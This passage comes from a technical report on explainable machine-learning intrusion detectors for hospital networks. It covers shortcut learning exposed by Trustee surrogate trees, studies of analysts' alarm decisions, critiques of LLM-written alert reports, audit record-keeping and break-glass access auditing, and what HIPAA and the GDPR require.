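| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 96.2% | 25.8% | 18.2% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | Not tested | 22.8% | Not tested |

The two deep networks were nearly perfect on attacks they had trained on but missed about three-quarters of the attacks they had not. The four detectors' scores in the first column are almost identical, so nobody could have predicted this from them. Two anomaly detectors trained only on benign traffic did not solve the problem either. The averages are rough because they give web attacks (104 flows in the cleaned data) the same weight as denial of service (171,634 flows).

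Splitting the data by time also raised the false-positive rate from the intended 1 percent to between 1.4 and 1.6 percent. In a hospital with a million flows a day, that increase would mean up to 6,000 extra false alarms a day. The change occurred within five days of recording on a single network.

### How Trustee looks for shortcuts

TRUSTEE, the tool that Kumar and Thing applied to Kitsune and three other detectors, is meant for finding such problems before anyone puts a model to use. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, designed it because they considered it generally impractical to replace black boxes with readable models in this field. It produces a surrogate decision tree in six steps:

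1. The software runs the black box on its training dataset and records the outputs.
2. It draws a random sample of these records, trains a tree on part of the sample to predict the black box's outputs, and tests the tree on the rest.
3. It collects the test records on which the tree and the black box disagree, and adds them to the dataset again with the black box's outputs, so that later trees see more of the difficult cases.
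4. After repeating steps 2 and 3, it keeps the tree that agrees best with the black box.
5. It cuts this tree down to the few branches that handle the most records.
6. It repeats the whole procedure and chooses, from the shortened trees, the one that agrees most often with the others.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with samples of 30 percent of the data, 10 rounds of 50 trees each, and 10 branches in the final tree. The software therefore trains 500 trees to produce one. The last step guards against an unlucky sample. When the researchers left it out and ran the procedure 50 times on one model, the trees usually agreed closely, but a few matched the others on only about 80 percent of records.

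For a detector that outputs labels, Trustee measures how well its surrogate tree agrees with the black box using an F1 score that treats the black box's output as correct. Suppose the black box labels 100 flows as attacks, the tree labels 110, and 95 flows are in both groups. The score for that label is 2 × 95 / (100 + 110), or about 0.90. The calculation doesn't use the true labels, so if the black box wrongly flags the hospital's printers, a good surrogate tree must flag them too.

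Along with the tree, the software produces a "trust report" for an expert to examine. It shows how many records follow each branch and how the values of the important inputs are distributed. It also shows how the black box's accuracy changes when engineers remove its most important inputs and retrain it. If the accuracy barely changes, the dataset probably contains several patterns that reveal the correct label.

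### What Trustee exposed in published detectors

Jacobs and colleagues examined a convolutional network that separated VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. The network read the first 784 bytes of each session. The surrogate tree tested only three of those bytes and matched all of the network's outputs.

The cause was how people had saved the recordings. Ordinary traffic always included Ethernet headers, but about 90 percent of the VPN samples did not, so the same byte position held different fields in the two groups. Byte 49 held the protocol number in VPN traffic and part of a machine's hardware address in the rest. The network could use this difference to reach a nearly perfect score without using anything about VPNs.

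Jacobs and colleagues then changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to imitate ordinary traffic. By the tree's rules, the network should have mislabelled all of them, but its F1 score stayed at 0.955 because it could use other shortcuts in the headers. The score fell to 0.398 only when the researchers randomly altered the first 128 bytes. Some of that drop may have come from the strangeness of the scrambled headers, but the first test still shows that the tree captured only some of the patterns the network could use, even though the two agreed perfectly on the dataset.

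A random forest trained on CICIDS2017 had a perfect score for Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server send back part of its memory. The test data contained as few as three examples of it, compared with about 680,000 of distributed denial of service. In the CICIDS2017 traffic, the attacker never closed the connection between requests, which made the server's largest packet unusually big and the total time between its packets unusually long. When Jacobs and colleagues used the same attack tool to produce 1,000 new examples but closed the connection after the server replied, the forest missed all of them.

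The short tree did not predict this failure. Its first test used only the size of the largest packet from the server, which was about the same in the new attacks, so the tree should still have recognised them. The researchers found the timing pattern by removing packet size from the data and checking which input took its place.

The third model, nPrintML, takes every bit in the headers of a flow's first five packets as input, 4,480 in all. The main branches of its tree tested the time-to-live, much as in the pump-server example above. In CICIDS2017, the attacks came from outside the network and the benign traffic from inside it. Most attacks also came from a computer running Kali Linux, which starts the time-to-live at 64, while the distributed denial of service came from Windows, which starts it at 128. When Jacobs and colleagues removed the time-to-live and other prominent fields and retrained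 the model, it still reached an F1 score of 0.990 using a single field of TCP options.

The medical-device LSTM in the Naples study also relied on the time-to-live, so engineers have reason to check where the attacking machines in that dataset were located.

### Traffic from another network

Jacobs and colleagues tested nPrintML on traffic from their own university campus, a test that few detectors get. They captured about 12 hours of traffic and labelled it with alerts from the rule-based detector Suricata. The sample contained 1,344 denial-of-service flows, 1,366 port scans and 1,337 flows that had triggered no alert.

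| | Share of these outputs that were right | Share of these flows found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 65.3% | 80.6% | 0.722 |
| Denial of service | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Port scan | 12.0% | 14.3% | 0.130 |
| Average | 25.6% | 31.5% | 0.282 |

The same model had an average F1 score of 0.999 on CICIDS2017, but on the campus it labelled most of the traffic benign and found none of the denial-of-service flows. Suricata makes mistakes too, so some of the outputs counted as wrong may have been right, but it is unlikely that all 1,344 were.

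The port scans show what went wrong. Most scans in the training data consisted of a single packet, so the model could identify them by the absence of a second one. The attackers on the campus usually sent a second packet to cancel the connection and avoid triggering a defence against flooding. An analyst would recognise both versions as the same attack.

This experiment is from 2022 and did not involve medical equipment, but the 2026 review by Islam and colleagues describes the same weakness in detectors for medical devices. They report that models trained on one benchmark often perform substantially worse in other healthcare environments, and conclude that many learn the peculiarities of their dataset. They compared the studies qualitatively and did not pool the results, so a hospital can't use the review to estimate how large a drop in performance to expect.

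Islam and colleagues screened 5,127 records and kept 24 studies, but that ratio does not measure how many detectors were good. Most of the excluded records were about other subjects, and 4,045 of the total came from Google Scholar, which returns many loosely related results. Of the 34 papers that were on the subject and reached the quality assessment, 10 failed. The remaining 24 include reviews, frameworks and work on related technologies as well as experiments with detectors.

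The detectors that reached accuracies above 95 percent were rarely tested under real healthcare conditions. Islam and colleagues found that researchers relied heavily on a few datasets, including CICIDS2017 and WUSTL-EHMS-2020. Evaluations typically used one dataset, a fixed split, synthetic traffic and a more even mix of attacks than occurs on a real network. Islam and colleagues call for tests at several hospitals, and Varol and Karakaya also list generalisation to other settings among the gaps in research on explainable detectors.

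### What a person can recognise in an explanation

An explanation shows which patterns a detector relies on, and a person may see at once that one of them has nothing to do with an attack. Arp and colleagues recommend explanation methods for finding such patterns, which a test score cannot reveal. In one of their experiments, most of the malicious Android apps came from Chinese app stores and the benign ones from Google Play. The detector was 99.4 percent accurate, but the web address of Google Play was among the five inputs that pointed most strongly to a benign app.

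Whether a pattern counts as a shortcut depends on what the detector is for. An unfamiliar address might be a reasonable warning sign on a pump server that contacts the same three machines all year, but only an artifact of the recorded data on an office computer. Jacobs and colleagues point out that even a very short surrogate tree does not necessarily reveal a shortcut, because some detection problems are easy and may not need machine learning at all. The reader has to know the network well enough to judge whether a pattern is a shortcut.

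One confirmed shortcut is enough to reject a detector, but explanations cannot show that no shortcut remains. Even a hundred sensible explanations do not establish what the detector will do with the next flow. Jacobs and colleagues say that finding none of the problems they look for does not make a model trustworthy. Their results support this, since the VPN network kept its score after they disabled the shortcut they had found with the tree.

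When Trustee shortens the tree, it keeps the branches that handle the most records. In a hospital, infusion pumps may produce only 2 percent of the traffic, so a shortcut that affects only the pumps could easily be in a branch that Trustee cuts. An engineer could run Trustee on the pumps' traffic alone if the hospital has enough of it.

### Tests that need no explanation

A hospital can learn a good deal about a detector without knowing how it reaches its scores. The most direct way is to run it silently, so that it scores live traffic and logs its alarms but cannot block anything. Staff can then count the alarms, investigate a random sample, and ask the wards what each isolation would have cut off. Arp and colleagues recommend trying a system in a real setting wherever ethics and privacy allow, because some problems don't appear in a laboratory.

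The trial has to be long enough for the decision it supports. If the detector runs silently for 30 days and never flags the pump server for isolation, the true rate of mistaken isolations could still be as high as one every ten days. By a standard statistical rule, when an event never occurs during a trial, the upper 95 percent limit on its rate is about 3 divided by the length of the trial. To show that mistakes happen less than once a year, the hospital would need three years without one, or three months without one across 12 similar servers.

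The hospital should also count errors separately for each type of device. The 1,000 or so daily false alarms in the first section's example might be spread like this:

| Device type | Benign flows a day | False alarms a day | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office computers | 900,000 | 450 | 0.05% |
| Imaging equipment | 79,900 | 150 | 0.19% |
| Infusion pumps and their servers | 20,000 | 400 | 2% |
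| All devices | 999,900 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The overall rate is the same as before, but the pumps have 40 times the false-positive rate of the office computers. A hospital that saw this table might let the detector block office computers automatically and send every alarm about a pump to an analyst.

A hospital can learn little about missed attacks from silent operation, because there may be no attacks during the trial, or some that nobody notices. To find out what the detector misses, the hospital has to stage attacks on spare equipment of each type. A small number of staged attacks limits what it can conclude. If the detector catches all 20 independent attacks staged on a pump, it could still be missing about one in seven.

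Staged attacks can also expose a shortcut if engineers vary the circumstances and the attack separately. For the detector in the opening example, they could launch the same attack from the server's floor, then do ordinary work from the laptop in the other building. If the detector flags the ordinary work but misses the attack, the engineers can see that it has failed without having to guess that the time-to-live was responsible. But they have to think of moving the laptop, and they would have to repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates the detector or the hospital buys a new model of pump.

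## Whether explanations help the people who must act

A silent trial can show how often a detector is wrong, but someone still has to decide what to do about the pump server when an alarm comes at night. An explanation is useful to the degree that people who have it make better decisions than people who don't. Faithfulness is a separate property because it concerns only the detector. For example, "The radius of the connection rose" may faithfully describe why Kitsune raised an alarm, but it gives the analyst nothing to act on. The analyst might be able to decide after learning that "The manufacturer moved its support service last night", even though this doesn't explain how the detector reached 0.95.

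Engineers can test an explanation's faithfulness with a detector and some traffic, but to test its usefulness they need people, decisions with known right answers, and a comparison group that gets no explanation.

### What four people need to know about the pump server

| Person | Decision | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Whether the new connection is an attack | Which program opened it, who owns the address, and whether anyone scheduled an update |
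| Biomedical engineer | How to cut the connection with the least harm | Which links the pumps need, and whether a partial isolation is ready to use |
| Ward clinician | How to keep treating patients safely | Which pumps will lose new orders and dose limits, for how long, and what to check by hand |
| Manager | Whether to authorise isolation | How likely an intrusion is, what each mistake could cost, and how fast staff could reconnect the server |

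A feature attribution helps only with the first row, and only partly. If it ranks the new destination highest, the analyst knows to look up the address. The engineer finds answers in device manuals and network plans, and the clinician needs a list of pumps. The manager needs a probability, which an attribution does not provide.

The analyst who reads an alert and the manager who can act on it may work for different organisations. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, quote an analyst at an outside monitoring company who could notify customers but had no authority to shut down their communications. In that arrangement, the analyst has to give reasons that will persuade a manager who has never seen the detector's screen.

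### What analysts say they want

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people working in security operations centres and interviewed 21, from seven centres in the aerospace, defence and security sectors. In the survey, 14 said their tools often raised false alarms, and 18 agreed that detection and first analysis need a human. Several interviewees complained of alarms that came without a usable reason. One incident responder had little respect for a tool that did not show why it had raised an alarm.

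The 99 percent in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. Alahmadi and colleagues found that most such alarms were what another interviewee called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects a condition that has a legitimate cause. The pump server's alarm would be a benign trigger if the manufacturer had moved its support service. The explanation "new destination" would then be true and faithful, but it would be equally true if the address belonged to an intruder.

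In the interviews, teams used knowledge of the organisation to tell the two cases apart. One team investigated a large outgoing connection until it learned that the customer had just bought the company at the other end. Another traced a surge of unfamiliar traffic to a security tool that colleagues had installed without telling anyone.

Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools, so most of the complaints are about commercial products whose signatures the vendor could simply publish.

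Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, in *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, studied how practitioners perceive machine-learning tools and their explanations. Seven participants did intrusion detection, four analysed alerts and three responded to incidents, while others assessed vulnerabilities or reverse-engineered malware. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, ask how much explanation analysts need, and in what format, when they must decide quickly.

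Research on what practitioners want can show designers what is missing from an alarm, but not whether adding it would improve analysts' decisions, because people may prefer an explanation that misleads them. Designers sometimes claim a benefit before testing it. For example, *PROVEX* (2025) claims in its full title to enhance analysts' trust, but leaves formal user studies with analysts to future work.

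### What happened when researchers measured decisions

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts at one security operations centre in German-speaking Europe. The analysts had 30 minutes to work through six cases drawn from real alarms at their centre. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why. They had their usual tools and records but no AI assistance.

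The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right, or 83 percent. They correctly explained only 22 of those 60 (the paper's case-by-case table adds up to 23), gave wrong or vague explanations for 35, and gave none for three. In one case, ordinary work by software developers had set off the alarm. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one of them could say why.

The correct answer for one of the six cases is uncertain, because the paper lists it as a false alarm in a table but as a true alarm in a footnote. Leaving that case out makes little difference. The analysts were right in 51 of the other 60 decisions, or 85 percent.

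Many participants said information was missing, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the asset database, which records what each machine does. The case they explained best was a scheduled security scan, and the analysts who explained it correctly had used the database to identify the scanner. A hospital might therefore gain more from showing "this server feeds 20 infusion pumps, update scheduled at 01:00" beside an alarm than from showing attribution scores. The study did not test such a display, and 12 people at one centre are too few to generalise from.

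A person's stated reason, like a detector's explanation, can be correct without being faithful to how the decision was made. Moosmann and colleagues compared each written reason with the actual cause of the alarm but did not test whether the analyst had relied on that reason, so an analyst who guessed and then found the right cause in the logs would have scored full marks.

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) tested software-supplied explanations with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. Every alert came with an AI recommendation, explained in one of four ways. One counterfactual explanation, for example, was that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats.

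| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload, 0–100 | Decisions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display of the AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Two or three sentences of prose | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence bar with optional prose | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The style of explanation mattered in this test. The last two rows both show better results than the first two, but the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Each percentage is based on 96 answers, so the gap between 65 and 82 percent is about 16 answers.

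However, no group saw the recommendation without an explanation, and none worked without the AI. The results therefore rank four explanation styles but don't show that any of them is better than no explanation. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, also calls for larger studies in working security centres. The simulated decisions, which took about 20 seconds, are also very different from decisions that could cut off a ward's pumps.

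Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy but required the most effort. This is consistent with *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* (Singh and Mulgund, 2025), which argues that explanations shift mental work rather than remove it. An analyst can make the extra effort for a single alarm about a pump server, but not for each of 1,000 alarms a day.

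### Accepting an explanation too readily

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that opaque systems can lead people either to over-rely on them, following output that is wrong, or to dismiss good advice. Explanations are supposed to help people tell correct output from incorrect output, but they can also make people more willing to accept both.

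Overall accuracy may not reveal the difference. Suppose explanations change an analyst's behaviour as follows:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms that lead to isolation | 80% | 96% |
| False alarms that lead to isolation | 30% | 46% |
| Accuracy on 50 real and 50 false alarms | 75% | 75% |

In a test with equal numbers of real and false alarms, the explanations seem to have no effect. In the hospital from the first section, with 99 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day, the same change would stop about 16 more malicious flows a day but also cause about 160 more mistaken isolations. A study of explanations therefore has to report decisions on real and false alarms separately.

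Rajhans does not report how often the AI's recommendations were wrong, or how participants performed when they were. The paper does say that novices tended to over-trust the prose explanations, which people read quickly and sometimes accepted uncritically. This finding is based on trust ratings and on how participants used the screen. Rajhans gives no separate accuracy figures for students and analysts.

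Rajhans measures "trust calibration" with a questionnaire about trust in automation, scaled from 0 to 100. Calibrated trust would mean following good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, but participants who trusted a faulty system completely could score 100. The score therefore doesn't show whether explanations led to better decisions. Neither does the count of changed decisions, because a person may change a right answer to a wrong one.

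Experts can also accept an explanation because it matches what they already believe. Bhusal and colleagues showed the output of several explanation methods to two security specialists, each with more than 10 years of experience. The malware specialist said at once that only methods that ranked a certain image-related property first were worth using. If the detector had relied on a shortcut, the specialist would have rejected every method that revealed it.

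The other specialist, who examined alarms from system logs, was surprised that about half the methods gave most weight to an event that seemed irrelevant. They wanted to know how confident each method was before choosing one. Bhusal and colleagues rated the log explanations low on agreement with expert knowledge and on usefulness for guiding a decision. Only one specialist was interviewed per task, so the interviews can reveal a problem but can't show how common it is.

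Alqazzaz cites work by Rosenbacke and colleagues on how explainable AI affects clinicians' trust. Such research concerns AI for clinical work, such as diagnosis, and its results can't simply be applied to network alarms. A doctor who doubts an AI's reading of a scan can look at the scan, examine the patient or order another test, but has no comparable way to check a claim that a server's outgoing traffic was abnormal. The doctor might accept that claim on the analyst's authority or ignore it.

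The distinction between trusting a system more and making better decisions should apply here too, because it does not depend on the subject. So should the need to test people on cases where the system is wrong. Clinicians also know which patients could not tolerate a delay in changing a dose, which the analyst does not. An explanation written only in network terms gives clinicians no opportunity to share that knowledge.

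### Reports written by language models

Few people outside a security team can understand a list of attribution scores. One response was EXP-SEC's translation of the scores into analysts' terms. Another is to have a language model write whole paragraphs of explanation. The 2026 survey of alert screening describes a system by Kaneko and colleagues that gives a language model details of the network protocol and the context. Analysts judged its explanations more accurate and actionable than the baseline model's outputs. They were judging the text, though, and could not see what the underlying model had relied on.

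Islam and Saha (2026), in *From Detection to Response*, go further and attach recommendations for action. Their system works in four steps:

1. Three neural networks score each flow as benign, denial of service or distributed denial of service, and the highest score decides the label.
2. The software picks five inputs and looks up a prepared sentence about each one.
3. It searches 14 security documents, cut into 5,234 passages, for the five passages most relevant to the label and the inputs.
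4. A language model running on the hospital's or company's own computer receives all this and writes a report with a rationale, an assessment of the threat and recommendations.

Islam and Saha compared 36 reports that a language model wrote using the retrieved passages with reports the same model wrote without them. They scored both sets automatically by similarity to a reference text. ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word phrases, rose from 0.14 without the passages to 0.31 with them. BLEU, which counts shared phrases of several lengths, rose from 0.06 to 0.20, and BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, rose from 0.87 to 0.90.

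These scores measure similarity to the reference, and a report can score high even when its advice is wrong. For example, a report with the advice "do not disconnect the infected server" contains every two-word phrase in the reference "disconnect the infected server".

The comparison was also made easier by having only three references, one for each label, so every denial-of-service report was compared with the same text, whichever machine it concerned. Islam and Saha assembled the references from published guidance, including documents that were also in the collection the system searched. They acknowledge that the system matched the wording by incorporating text directly from the references. The scores therefore show that retrieval worked, but not that the reports were right about a particular alarm. Islam and Saha report no test with analysts, although they claim that an analyst who receives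 such a report "can proceed directly to implementation".

**A fluent report may not describe the detector's reasons.** The language model does not receive the detector's calculation. It receives the label, the confidence, details of the flow, and five inputs under a heading that calls them the most influential in the decision. The method section describes choosing these inputs by their gradients, but for the experiments Islam and Saha also chose five inputs per dataset from their own knowledge of security. If those went into the reports, the language model would have presented the same five inputs as the detector's reasons for every flow in a dataset.

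The prepared sentences add further interpretation. In the paper's example, a time-to-live of 245 is described as a value that "may indicate packet spoofing". An engineer who saw only the time-to-live at the top of a ranking might suspect a shortcut like the one in the previous section, but the report would already present it as a plausible sign of an attack.

An error in the label would also affect the whole report, because the software searches for guidance on the attack named in the label. For one dataset, Islam and Saha relabelled several other kinds of attack, including reconnaissance, as distributed denial of service. A detector trained on these labels could correctly flag an intruder exploring the network, but the report would then recommend defences against a flood of traffic from many machines.

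This system would handle the pump server badly. The server's single modest connection fits neither attack label, but the detector would have to choose one of them or call it benign. Reports on denial of service recommended measures such as blocking the source address, which here is the server's own. The paper also assigns a fully automated response when confidence is 0.95 or higher, so the server could be offline before anyone read the report.

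Language models can also investigate an alert instead of explaining a detector. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), two doctoral students worked as analysts in a security operations centre and built an assistant that could investigate alerts by itself. Their colleagues could use it for the last four months of the fieldwork, and the researchers asked whether analysts would close tickets on its advice. This tests behaviour in real work, which interviews cannot do. However, analysts may also close tickets on bad advice, so acceptance has to be compared with what each alert turned out to be.

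An assistant of this kind could help without explaining the detector. For instance, it could link to the record of the manufacturer's signature on the update, which the analyst could check in a minute. The analyst could not check the assistant's explanation of why a neural network gave a score of 0.95.

### Testing explanations with hospital staff

Alahmadi and colleagues, Moosmann and colleagues, and Rajhans worked with security staff or students, and none of them asked hospital staff whether to isolate clinical equipment. Their results therefore don't show whether an explanation would help a ward clinician or a hospital manager on the night of the pump server's alarm.

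A hospital could use a simulation to test whether explanations help. Teams of an analyst, an engineer, a clinician and a manager would each handle a series of alarms. Researchers would randomly assign each team to see the score alone, the score with an attribution, or the score with facts from the maintenance schedule and asset database. Most of the alarms should be false, as they would be in practice, and some false ones should come with a convincing explanation. The researchers would record mistaken isolations, missed intrusions and the time taken, and ask clinicians how each decision would have affected patients.

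Such a study would have to be larger than those above. Researchers would need about 140 independent decisions on false alarms in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in mistaken isolations from 30 to 46 percent, at a 5 percent significance level. Several decisions by the same team provide less information than the same number by different teams, so a single hospital would probably have to run the study with other hospitals.

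## Reconstructing and contesting a decision afterwards

The people who later judge a decision were usually not present when it was made. A week after the pump server was isolated, a safety officer may ask whether that was justified, or a nurse may challenge an account suspension. In an audit, a reviewer reconstructs and judges one such decision, with more time than the analyst had but using only what the hospital kept.

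### What a reviewer needs

| Record to keep | What it shows about the pump server |
|---|---|
| The flow, and the earlier traffic that affected its score | Whether the software update was still raising the score |
| The version of the model, and of the program that prepares its inputs | Which detector produced the alarm |
| The score, and the threshold that night | Whether 0.95 was enough for isolation |
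| The response rule | Whether the policy allowed full isolation or only a block on one connection |
| Who approved the action, and when | Whether a person decided, and had the authority to do so |
| The explanation on the screen, with its method, settings and baseline | What the analyst had reason to believe |

With these records, a reviewer can find out where a decision went wrong. For example, the software may have calculated the score correctly and the analyst may have followed the policy, but the policy may have allowed full isolation when blocking one connection would have been enough.

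Unlike the analyst, the reviewer also knows how the night ended. If the new address turned out to belong to the manufacturer, the isolation looks careless, although the analyst may have had no way to find that out at two in the morning. The hospital should therefore also keep the maintenance schedule as it stood that night, without later corrections.

### Decisions that nobody can reproduce

The traffic from before the alarm is the hardest record to keep. Kitsune does not store the packets or its 115 statistics, and at its slowest setting a packet's weight in those statistics takes about 11 minutes to fall to 1 percent. A reviewer would therefore need at least 11 minutes of earlier traffic to recalculate a score from the packets. On a link carrying one gigabit per second, that is about 83 gigabytes, and a full day of traffic is 10.8 terabytes.

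Saving the statistics takes much less space than saving the packets. At eight bytes each, the 115 statistics for one alarm take up 920 bytes, so 1,099 alarms a day would need about one megabyte. With only the statistics, a reviewer could rerun the model but could not check whether the program had calculated them correctly. A hospital might save the statistics for every alarm, and the packets only for alarms that lead to active response. Those packets may contain patient data, so the archive would need protection.

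Retraining can also make an earlier decision hard to check. Suppose the vendor retrains the detector on Tuesday, and the new version gives Monday's record a score of 0.91. Under a policy that requires 0.95 for isolation, the server would have stayed connected. This doesn't show that Monday's isolation broke the policy, because the old model may have produced 0.95. Repeating the old training may not reproduce that model. Even with the same starting weights and order of examples, processors can add numbers in a different sequence, which can change the rounding.

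The remedy is to save each version of the model, which can take little storage. The convolutional network in the Naples study had 700,000 parameters, which take up 2.8 megabytes at four bytes each. If the detector runs on the vendor's computers, the hospital cannot save the file itself and has to require the vendor to do so.

A reviewer who reruns LIME or Kernel SHAP on the same model and input may not get the explanation the analyst saw, because both methods use randomly altered copies of the input. The hospital can save the seed, the number that starts the random draws, but saving the original explanation is simpler and more reliable.

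A decision is easier to rerun if the detector's rules are readable, because a reviewer can apply them by hand. The reviewer still needs the original input and the rule as it was when the detector made the decision.

### Why someone opened a patient's record

Refusing access to a record can harm the patient, so many hospitals provide emergency access, also called "break-glass" access. A doctor or nurse who lacks permission to open a record can declare an emergency. The system then opens the record, logs the access for audit and marks it for review.

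Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) note in *Explanation-Based Auditing* that residents and medical students may change departments as often as once a week, which makes precise access rules hard to maintain. Hospitals therefore typically give more people ordinary permission to open a record than need it, and look for misuse in the log afterwards.

An anomaly detector can flag an unusual entry in that log, and a feature attribution can show what made it unusual. Fabbri and LeFevre instead tried to explain the access by finding the user's legitimate reason for opening the record. They observed that this reason is often recorded elsewhere in the hospital's database.

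In their method, an explanation is a path through the database that starts at the patient in the log entry and ends at the user. Suppose Dr. Dave opened Alice's record. The path is

patient in the log = patient in an appointment; doctor in that appointment = user in the log

The software can turn the path into the sentence "Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave." An appointment between Alice and another doctor does not by itself explain Dr. Dave's access, because the path does not lead back to Dr. Dave. A general path of this kind is called an explanation template, and it can explain many accesses. A template either matches an access or doesn't, so the reader has no probability to interpret.

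The software can also find templates by itself. It builds paths one link at a time and drops any path that matches too few accesses, because adding a link can never increase the number of matches. An administrator then reviews the remaining templates.

Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. A few simple templates explained 90 percent of the accesses. But most of these were repeat accesses, which the software explained by the user's earlier access to the same record. Templates for appointments, visits and documents explained only 11 percent of first accesses.

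One reason was that an appointment names the doctor but not the nurses who work with the doctor. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore used the log to infer who works together. The strength of the link between users u and v is

W(u, v) = Σᵢ 1/nᵢ²

where the sum runs over the patients whose records both users opened, and nᵢ is the number of users who opened patient i's record. If two nurses both opened one record that three people had seen and another that only the two of them had seen, their link is 1/9 + 1/4, or about 0.36. A record that half the hospital has opened adds almost nothing. A clustering program then sorted the users into groups, which included recognisable ones such as the cancer centre. With these groups, the templates explained over 94 percent of all accesses on the last day of the log.

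To check that the templates did not explain everything, the researchers added an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random user with a random patient. In one setting, about 93 percent of the first accesses that the templates explained were real. That share fell to 66 percent when the database also included laboratory, medication and radiology records.

Real misuse is harder to detect than these fakes because people who snoop do not choose patients at random. A nurse who looks up a neighbour admitted to the ward where the nurse works has the same links to that patient as colleagues with a good reason to look. The repeat-access template is even weaker, because a snooper's first look at a record would count as an explanation for the second.

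An unexplained access isn't necessarily suspicious either. At 6 percent, a week's log would contain about 270,000 of them. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology and a nursing service that helps with intravenous lines across the hospital. Software that suspended accounts for unexplained accesses would lock out some of the staff patients need most urgently. Fabbri and LeFevre proposed the method to inform patients and reduce what auditors have to examine, which are safer uses than suspending accounts.

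*Explanation-Based Auditing* is 15 years old. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a 2014 method by Menon and colleagues that compares each access with the behaviour of similar users, but used past data from a single site and left out context such as the time of day. The same paper cites a 2020 review by Rule and colleagues, who found that many studies of audit logs lacked the context needed to interpret an access.

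### A nurse locked out at night

Suppose a nurse uses emergency access at 02:40 to open the record of a patient on another ward. A detector scores the access 0.96, mainly because of the hour and the unfamiliar ward, and the software suspends the nurse's account a minute later. The nurse has to find a colleague to read out the dose. The nurse contests the suspension the next day.

The reviewer finds these entries:

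| Source | Entry |
|---|---|
| Access log | 02:40, the nurse opened the patient's record through emergency access |
| Medication orders | 02:31, Dr. Shah ordered a drug for the patient |
| Inferred groups | Dr. Shah and the nurse belong to the same group |
| Detector log | 02:40, score 0.96, threshold 0.95, automatic suspension |

The path from the patient to the nurse runs through the drug order and Dr. Shah, so the explanation would be "The patient had a medication order from Dr. Shah, and the nurse works with Dr. Shah." The detector's explanation is also correct, because the access was unusual. The reviewer could conclude that the nurse had a good reason for the access, that the software followed its rule, and that the rule should have taken the drug order into account.

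If Dr. Shah had entered the order at 02:50, the same path would exist, but the order could not have been the reason for an access at 02:40. Fabbri and LeFevre's templates can include extra conditions, such as requiring one event to come before another. Their software did not discover such conditions automatically, so an administrator would have to add them.

A matching path shows only that the nurse could have had a legitimate reason, so the reviewer may need to ask the nurse and Dr. Shah what happened.

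### Whether the law requires an explainable detector

Papers often cite legal compliance as a reason for making detectors explainable. Si-ahmed, Al-Garadi and Boustia (2024), in *Explainable Machine Learning-Based Security and Privacy Protection Framework*, write that "international organizations" such as HIPAA mandate explainability and transparency. HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, is a United States law. The table compares it with three other texts that might apply to a hospital's detector.

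| Text | Does it cover the detector? | Explanation | Record | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA technical safeguards | It covers systems that hold patient data, and a detector can help to monitor them | No | Yes | No |
| FDA guidance on device cybersecurity | Only if the detector is part of a medical device | No | Recommended | No |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Only for certain automated decisions about a person | Yes, for that person | A copy of the person's data | Usually available on request |
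| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Usually not | For some decisions | Yes | Yes |

The "audit controls" standard in HIPAA's Security Rule (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*) requires a hospital to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic patient data. This includes the pump server, which handles patients' orders and readings. An intrusion detector could be one of those mechanisms even if no one can explain its scores.

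The same section requires a procedure for obtaining necessary patient data in an emergency. If a detector can suspend every route to a record, the hospital may have trouble meeting this requirement, however good the detector's explanations are.

A revision of the Security Rule has been under discussion. Epstein Becker Green's *HIPAA Security Rule Redline* (2025), a law firm's marked-up copy, includes a definition of "workstation" that covers servers. The eCFR text of 9 July 2026 still lists the section's last amendment as 2013, so the revision had not changed these safeguards by then.

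The FDA's nonbinding cybersecurity guidance for manufacturers that want to sell medical devices recommends that the devices detect and log security events. That could affect a detector that the manufacturer builds into the pump server, but not one that the hospital buys separately to watch its network.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closest to requiring an explanation. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give an opinion and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles anyone subject to such an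 automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

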